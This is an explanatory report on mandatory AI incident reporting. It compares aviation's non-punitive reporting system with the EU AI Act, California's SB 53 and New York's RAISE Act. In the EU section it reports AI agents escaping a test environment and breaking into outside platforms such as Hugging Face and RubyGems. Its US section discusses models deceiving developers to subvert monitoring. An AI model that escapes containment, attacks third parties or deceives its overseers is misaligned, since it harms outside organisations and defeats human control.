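# Mandatory AI Incident Reporting and Non-Punitive Learning

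## What makes an incident report non-punitive, and how does aviation do it?

Incident reporting means writing down what went wrong with a system and sending the account to someone who can act on it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and railways have done this for decades, and laws adopted in the European Union, California and New York now extend the duty to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. Events that could have caused harm but did not are called near misses, and they are much more common than harmful ones. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite one estimate that they are up to 300 times as frequent.

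A near miss leaves no wreckage, so the best record of it is often the memory of the person involved, who may also have broken a rule. A pilot who misread a chart, for example, knows the most about the mistake but risks punishment by describing it. William Reynard, who directed the US aviation reporting system described in this section, observed in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that accident investigators are generally good at establishing what happened but less good at establishing why, partly because fear of liability keeps people from admitting error. Earlier reporting schemes had disappointed because people hesitated to describe their own mistakes to an authority that could discipline them.

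Software engineers face the same problem with outages, and many teams respond with a review usually called a blameless postmortem. After a service fails, the people involved write a timeline of what they saw, believed and did. The group then looks for causes in the system, such as a misleading dashboard, a missing test, or a command that could delete a database without confirmation. It starts from the assumption that the engineer acted sensibly on the information available and that a colleague in the same position would probably have done the same. Managers agree in advance not to punish the mistake, but their promise covers only their own company and does not bind a regulator or a court.

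A blameless review serves safety learning, which uses reports to find causes and prevent repetition. Accountability uses them to make those responsible correct a failure, pay for it or answer for it. Accountability can be useful too. Wei and Heim cite a finding that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because it deterred careless firms. But when they reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States, they found few reporting systems that pursued both aims, because the two tend to require opposite designs. For example, a voluntary scheme that sends reports straight to a regulator will receive few reports if people expect to be fined for what they disclose.

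### Four protections

"Non-punitive" can refer to any of four promises, and a reporting system may include only some of them. An engineer might, for example, report having switched off a safety filter by mistake.

When a report is confidential, the agency that receives it knows the engineer's name and must limit who else learns the name or sees the report. A leak or a court order could still expose the name, because the agency keeps it on file. To de-identify the report, the agency deletes the name and every detail that points to the engineer or anyone else involved. The agency then has no name to leak, but it also can't contact the engineer with more questions.

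A use restriction bars an authority or court from using the report as evidence against the engineer, even if everyone knows who wrote it. The authority can still prove the same lapse from server logs or a colleague's testimony. In that case, only a waiver of sanction helps the engineer, because it is a promise to impose no penalty even when the authority has found a violation.

In aviation's legal terms, the use restriction is called "use immunity" and the waiver is called "transactional immunity". Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably start without the waiver, but he called use immunity essential.

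### One pilot's report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) combines all four. It grew out of a crash on December 1, 1974, when TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. NASA's *ASRS*, the agency's own case for the system, reports that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and survived. The crew told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

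The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started and ran a national reporting programme in spring 1975. It offered a limited waiver of penalties from the start, but most aviation organisations opposed the programme. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish anybody in aviation, to take over the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. Report volume rose about tenfold, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal history. A waiver was available both before and after the change, so sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably caused much of the increase, although NASA's involvement also won the endorsement of the main pilots' and controllers' organisations.

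The FAA's current rules are in advisory circular 00-46F, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). A pilot who climbs above an assigned altitude through inattention, notices, and comes back down can file a report with NASA, on paper or online. NASA first screens the report for crimes, accidents, and urgent safety information. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Both include the pilot's name. NASA also sends urgent safety information to the FAA, but only after removing the names. Eisenbraun notes that NASA did not screen reports for breaches of the flying regulations.

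The pilot's name and contact details are on a detachable identity strip. While NASA has the strip, an analyst, who may not also work for the FAA or an airline, can call the pilot to ask about anything missing from the narrative. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. The strip is the pilot's only proof of having filed, which matters if the FAA opens a case. Next, analysts replace the names of people and companies, and the aircraft's identifying numbers, with neutral substitutes.

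What remains goes into a database that anyone can search. NASA also prints extracts in a monthly bulletin, *Callback*, and issues alerts about more urgent hazards. In the 1970s, a pilot reported that controllers at Las Vegas had cleared a descent to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

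### What the waiver covers

The FAA may meanwhile have learned of the altitude error from radar or from a controller. It will not ask NASA for the report, and a federal regulation forbids it to use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, except for information about crimes and accidents. It can still build a case from its own evidence. If it does, the pilot produces the strip and claims the waiver, for which the FAA sets four conditions:

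- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the competence to hold a licence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the pilot in violation in the five years before the event.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known of it.

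A pilot who meets all four conditions faces no civil penalty or suspension. The FAA may still record a finding of violation, which disqualifies the pilot from the waiver for the next five years. The regulation restricts only the FAA's enforcement actions, so a passenger can still sue. The pilot's main protection against a private lawsuit is practical rather than legal, because NASA keeps no document with a name on it after it returns the strip and removes identifying details from the text.

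### How the waiver shrank

The 1976 terms were much more generous. If anyone filed a report in time, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved in the incident. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and if one did, the FAA closed its investigation.

In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. According to Eisenbraun, Bond's evidence was that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had to abandon another 116 because of the immunity. He also cited at least one airline that was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

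Pilots and controllers predicted that reporting would collapse, as it had before. When the FAA revoked immunity under a scheme for reporting near collisions that it ran from 1968 to 1971, reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association said no pilot or controller would supply details that the FAA could then use to build a case. The plan did not change the anonymity of reports, but his misreading of it could still discourage reporting because he led a union of 30,000 members. Congressman John Burton found from Bond's numbers that about 28% of the lost cases had failed only because the FAA missed its 45-day window.

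The two sides compromised, and the new terms took effect on July 1, 1979. They kept the waiver but limited it to people who had filed a report, could prove it, and had no earlier violation on record. The five-year limit on that record came later. The FAA also wrote the use restriction, previously an agency promise, into its regulations.

Reporting did not collapse after the waiver was tightened. ASRS had been receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change. By the late 1990s it was receiving 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and AOPA, the association of US private pilots and aircraft owners, gives 94,302 for 2017. Wei and Heim put the total since the system began at over 2 million. Reynard believed the tightening probably saved ASRS, because the broad waiver would in time have provoked the FAA into ending both the waiver and the programme. He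 ran the programme, so he was not a neutral judge, but Bond had already come close to ending the waiver.

The growth does not show that narrowing the waiver was harmless, because none of these figures isolates the years just after 1979, when a dip would have appeared. Once each crew member needed a personal strip, a single incident could produce two or three reports instead of one, as Eisenbraun foresaw. Many airlines now run internal reporting programmes and pass copies to NASA, which also adds to the count. The system may have survived because the waiver had always mattered for only a minority of reports. In the late 1970s, only about 3% of reports touched on an FAA enforcement matter. The Transportation Research Board, a US research body, describes immunity as a strong motive for filing but not the only one.

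The 2 million reports also don't measure how many accidents were prevented. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air, so a rise in reports of one kind of error may mean only that more pilots are reporting it. But the reports do provide candour. More than 70% of those NASA had received by the mid-1990s contained an admission of human error.

### The railway copy

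Low participation in a similar system for railways suggests that design alone doesn't explain aviation's result. In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) started the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which was modelled on ASRS and has been run by NASA since 2010. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit for Congress, found that 23 of nearly 800 railways participated, none of them among the seven largest freight railways. The participating railways employed about 23% of the workers who could have been eligible.

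The auditors asked 14 railways why they had not joined. Ten said they already had an internal reporting system. Six objected to the limits on discipline, and some of those feared that workers would report only to escape punishment. Five complained of delay because NASA holds each report for at least 30 days to protect the reporter. Five doubted the confidentiality. One small railway had so few employees and incidents that colleagues could guess who had written a report with no name on it, and a large one disliked having FRA inspectors on the teams that review reports.

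Anyone in aviation can file with ASRS because the FAA waives a penalty that it would impose itself. Railway workers mostly fear discipline from their employers, so C3RS works only where the employer has signed an agreement not to discipline them, and most employers have declined to sign.

After a Norfolk Southern train derailed and burned at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the big freight railways promised to join the reporting program. Transport Topics' *Railroads Resist Joining Safety Hotline* attributed the delay to a dispute over whether the railways could still discipline some of the workers who reported. Two of the railways began partial trials, and in March 2025 the FRA dissolved the group negotiating the terms. The rail union BLET now counts 30 participants, all short-line or passenger railways.

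Accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at railways after they joined C3RS, compared with 3% at other railways over the same period, according to an FRA analysis cited in CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. But the railways chose whether to join, and those willing to give up discipline in exchange for information may have been improving anyway. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference was due to C3RS.

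### Pilots and companies

The AI laws require companies to report, while ASRS protects individuals who choose to report, and this difference matters more than any detail of the waiver.

A company that must report can still disclose as little as possible. Reynard thought compulsory systems might gather more reports than voluntary ones, but that the reports might be more superficial. De-identification, the strongest of the ASRS protections, also works less well for AI companies. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a description of the failure may be enough to show whose model it was. Wei and Heim found that in most compulsory systems for companies, at least the recipient knows who filed the report. They also doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard technical details, would volunteer information as airlines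 have.

A waiver granted to the company would not stop it from dismissing the engineer who saw the failure, so what reaches the authority depends first on whether the company's own reviews are blameless in practice.

Aviation has mandatory reporting too. The FAA states that ASRS does not replace the reports that other rules require, and its protections do not cover accidents. A law that requires an AI company to report deaths or serious damage therefore mostly covers the kind of event for which ASRS gives pilots no protection.

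## What must be reported under the EU AI Act, and how can the report be used?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a law of this kind and contains two duties to report. The first applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that put them on the market under their own names. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I of the Act), and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or ranking emergency calls (Annex III). The second applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and only this duty has had any practical effect so far.

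### What counts as serious

Providers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents". Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
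- serious harm to property or the environment

In September 2025 the European Commission published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* to clarify these terms. Under the draft, a system can lead to harm indirectly, as when a recruitment system discards qualified applicants because of their ethnicity and the employer considers only the rest. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count, and a disruption is irreversible if, for example, it disables a power substation that would take years to replace. Article 3(49) does not require that a breach of fundamental rights be serious, but the Commission would count only significant interference on a large scale, to spare authorities reports that require no action.

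Near misses fall outside the definition because the event must lead to harm. If an AI system ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint and a dispatcher notices in time, the provider has nothing to report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose framework the Commission wants to follow where possible, calls such an event an "AI hazard" and reserves "AI incident" for actual harm. The Commission's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications and sharp drops in accuracy, but these are reportable only if they lead to one of the listed harms. Article 73 will therefore miss most of the events that an aviation-style reporting system would collect. Other EU laws are broader. For example, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires operators of essential services to report incidents that could cause severe disruption, even if they haven't done so.

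### From the first alarm to the Commission

Suppose an emergency call centre uses an AI system to rank calls. The system puts a man with a heart attack near the bottom, and he dies before an ambulance arrives. The call centre is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, and must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the call centre.

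Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) in the country where the incident occurred. For most serious incidents, the provider must report once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, which the provider must report as soon as it establishes or suspects that the system was a cause. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

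The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft applies this to any change that could hamper the assessment, including updating the software of the components involved, overwriting training data and modifying logs. Engineers who normally restore service at once and hold a blameless review afterwards may have to notify a regulator before they install the fix.

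The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Under the EU's market surveillance rules, these can include a recall. National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority also informs the public bodies that enforce those rights. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU system for not requiring an independent external investigation.

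Some providers have less to report under Article 73 because other laws already cover them. Makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to providers of Annex III systems who have equivalent reporting duties under other laws. The draft guidance applies this exception to AI that manages electricity, gas or water supplies, so a failure that damages the grid would usually be reported under NIS2 instead. Article 73 does not apply to cars or aircraft at all.

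### A duty without any systems to apply to

Providers of high-risk systems do not have to report under Article 73 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements for them, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

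The reporting duty in Article 73 is in Chapter IX, whose start date has not changed, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, concludes in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the reporting duty will start on the same two dates as those rules.

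A central bank's reading of EU law isn't binding, but the amended Article 111(2) supports it. When a high-risk system reaches the market before the relevant Chapter III date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every high-risk system now on sale falls under this exemption, so Article 73 does not yet apply to any system.

The exemption will also continue after the postponement ends. According to the recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the regulation, the exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without any duty to report, as long as its design did not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

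Industrial machinery has left Article 73 entirely. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The amendment also changed who receives some reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), certain providers will report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They include companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model and providers of high-risk systems within very large online platforms. For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold a hiring tool built on its own model, but an independent firm that built a similar tool on the same model would report to a national authority. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, Annex I products and some systems used by police and banks.

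The AI Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the harm occurred in Spain and the representative is in Ireland, the Office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to inform the Spanish authority.

### What an authority may do with the report

Both the national authorities and the AI Office can punish the companies that report to them. The US aviation regulator had the same power before it handed its reports to NASA, but it offered a limited waiver of penalties, and the AI Act offers no such waiver.

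Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain and to protect trade secrets and source code in particular. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still exchange information with each other and issue warnings. De-identifying reports would defeat their purpose, because an authority cannot inspect or recall a system without knowing whose it is.

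Article 78 limits who may see a report, but it does not stop an authority from using the report against the company that sent it. The closest thing to a use restriction is the new Article 75a(8), which lets the AI Office use information it collects with its investigative powers only for the purposes of the Act, including fines. This restriction may not cover incident reports, which companies send under a different article. The European Union's amending regulation also leaves the Office free to disclose and use information "necessary to prove an infringement". For large online platforms, a recital adds that authorities should not reuse information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the EU's Digital Services Act, or the reverse, unless the company agrees.

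A company can also be punished for failing to report, but the size of the penalty depends on who supervises it. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of listed provisions, but the reporting duty in Article 73 is not among them. National authorities must therefore rely on Article 99(1), which requires each member state to set penalties for any infringement, so the penalty for not reporting may differ between countries. A provider that has no procedure for reporting incidents could still face the larger fine, because such a procedure is part of the quality management system that the listed provisions require. Under the new Article 75c(4)(a), the AI Office can impose fines on the Article 99(4) scale for any infringement, and it must publish its decision with the company's name.

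Reporting does not protect a company from a fine for the violation that caused the incident. Under Article 99(7), authorities setting the fine must consider whether the company itself reported the infringement and how well it cooperated. A company that reports candidly may therefore pay less, but it cannot know in advance how much less.

The Commission's draft guidance combines safety learning with accountability. It gives four aims for the reporting duty: early warning, clear accountability for providers, timely correction and public trust. It contains no promise about how authorities will use reports. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025), which accompanied the draft, also names accountability as an aim. It invited comments until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August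 2026. None appears to have been published by early December 2026, and Latvijas Banka still described the text as a draft after the July amendments.

### What an injured person can obtain

People harmed by an AI system may be able to obtain the same records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, which is difficult when the evidence is on the manufacturer's servers.

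Article 9 of the directive addresses this problem by letting the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once claimants have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. The directive has no exemption for incident reports. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut that presumption.

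In the emergency call example, the man's family could ask for the report that the provider sent to the authority, along with its risk assessment and the notes of its internal review. Article 78 would do little to protect the provider, because it restricts how the authority handles information, not a court's power over the company's own copy. A recall or other safety intervention by the authority could also help the family, because a court must take such interventions into account when deciding whether a product is defective. A provider's lawyers therefore have reason to keep the investigation file short. Courts have not yet shown how they will balance disclosure against confidentiality under the new rules.

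Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company whose servers were hacked by an AI agent cannot use it. The directive also does not cover discrimination by a hiring system as a type of damage. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with disclosure rules for high-risk systems but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

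### The duty on the largest models

The reporting duty that already matters, Article 55(1)(c), applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report the relevant information to the AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

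Article 55 doesn't specify how many days developers have to report a serious incident, and Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, not for models. Commitment 9 of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, sets the deadlines. The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident.

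| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Largest models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, a developer updates its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report should analyze root causes, including any safeguards that failed. It covers near misses only as background, when they are part of a pattern connected to the serious incident.

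The first prominent case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed its models' role on 21 July. OpenAI also notified the AI Office.

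Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed the incident and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. It also filed no report about its agents turning a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly, and notes that the law does not make the threshold clear.

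It is also unclear whether the Act covers accidents during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, so an escape involving only unreleased models might be harder to bring under the Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope.

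Regulators still investigated OpenAI after it notified the Commission. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The attack on Hugging Face was already public, so the Commission might have asked the same questions if OpenAI had never notified it.

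act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's reporting template for the largest models, notes the Commission's assurance that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This prevents the Commission from arguing that a developer conceded a violation by filing a report, but not from using the facts in the report.

Suppose a developer reports that its staff switched off a monitoring tool to speed up a test. The Commission could cite this as evidence of poor risk management, request the logs and impose a fine, although it could not treat the filing itself as a confession. A use restriction like the one in US aviation would stop the Commission from relying on the report, and a waiver would rule out the fine. The template is also not legislation, so it cannot stop a court from ordering disclosure of the report in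 a claim for damages.

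## What do California and New York require, and what protects a company that reports?

California and New York each have a reporting law for developers of the most powerful AI models, and both laws require less than the EU does. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later and repeats most of SB 53's wording, including its definition of a reportable incident.

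### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold. They must report "critical safety incidents", which are of four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
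- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share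 price does not count as damage.

SB 53 excludes most near misses because deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report even if it causes no harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

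Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form has four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model

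The SB 53 report form does not have to cover causes, failed safeguards or corrective measures. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. A developer could therefore comply fully and still tell the state almost nothing that would help another company avoid the same failure. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for a root cause analysis.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because so few companies are covered, its descriptions may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

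The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer is "large", with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. Smaller frontier developers must report but face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, and they can be fined for failing to follow it. This could discourage candour, because an honest account of an incident may reveal that the company broke its own framework.

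### What New York changes

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), brought it much closer to SB 53. These are the main remaining differences:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
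| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Annual summaries from | 2027 | 2028 |

New York's deadline is shorter, and it may also start earlier. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In California, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a company must report only once an incident has definitively taken place. A New York developer with strong evidence that its model deceived its monitors would therefore have to report before it finished investigating.

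New York's office can also write rules that require more information, including information gathered after an incident, and could use them to require an analysis of causes. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. Both offices can let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but developers who use that option in New York must send the state office copies of their federal reports.

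California's requirements may still grow. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

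### Confidential, but usable as evidence

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist or competitor cannot get one with a records request. New York's exemption still applies when the office shares a report with another government body. California's legislature justified its exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

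The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Officials can still share the reports with others in government. In California, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state attorney general, who enforces the RAISE Act.

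Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains a use restriction or a waiver of sanction. Suppose a large developer reports that a model deceived its monitoring system, and adds that staff had skipped a test promised in the company's framework. Filing on time means the developer avoids a penalty for failing to report, but the attorney general can still sue over the skipped test and use the report as evidence. Congress included a use restriction in its 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, so the states had a precedent to follow.

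California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception should protect a developer whose early account turns out to be wrong, but it does not help one whose accurate account reveals a violation.

Staying silent doesn't guarantee protection either, because a state investigator can demand the facts whether or not a company has filed a report. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta still opened an investigation and, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, subpoenaed the company.

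### Discovery and the internal review

Private plaintiffs can obtain documents too. The RAISE Act states that it creates no private right to sue over violations, and only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty. But both laws preserve existing rights and remedies, so if an AI agent broke into a company's servers, that company could still sue the developer for negligence.

It could then use discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which one side can compel the other to hand over documents. Its lawyers could request the developer's copy of the incident report, along with system logs, staff messages and the blameless review. As in the EU, the confidentiality of the agency's copy would not block the request. A judge might restrict who could read the documents, but the plaintiff's lawyers would normally still have access.

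The developer has two main grounds for refusing. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the plaintiff's lawyers can still question an engineer under oath about what happened.

A dispute over a data breach at the bank Capital One shows how difficult it can be to protect an investigation report. In 2019 a hacker obtained personal data on about 100 million people in the United States. Capital One's outside law firm arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate and report to the firm. When customers sued and asked for the report, Capital One argued that it was work product.

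A federal magistrate judge in Virginia rejected that argument in May 2020 and ordered Capital One to hand over the report. A district judge upheld the order the following month. The bank had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work before the breach, and it first paid for the investigation from a budget for business-critical expenses. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

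The decision does not bind courts in California or New York, and different facts could lead to a different result. But it gives companies a reason to have lawyers run the investigation from the start. The lawyers can hire the investigators under a new contract, define the work as preparation for litigation, and limit who reads the results. Some companies may run a separate technical review for their engineers, but a plaintiff could probably obtain that review.

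These precautions make it harder to learn from incidents. A blameless review is most useful when every engineer who might repeat the mistake can read it, but wide circulation helped Capital One's opponents show that its report served ordinary business purposes. Sharing the report with regulators also counted against the bank. An AI developer might therefore send the state the four required items and keep its full analysis with its lawyers.

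### What whistleblower protection covers

SB 53 protects employees who report on their employer, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that it has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but does not have to be right.

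If the company dismisses such an employee, the employee can sue but must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

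Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. They must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and quarterly updates to the company's officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, and late amendments removed contractors from its coverage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the changes for narrowing who is eligible. Employees outside the covered group can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

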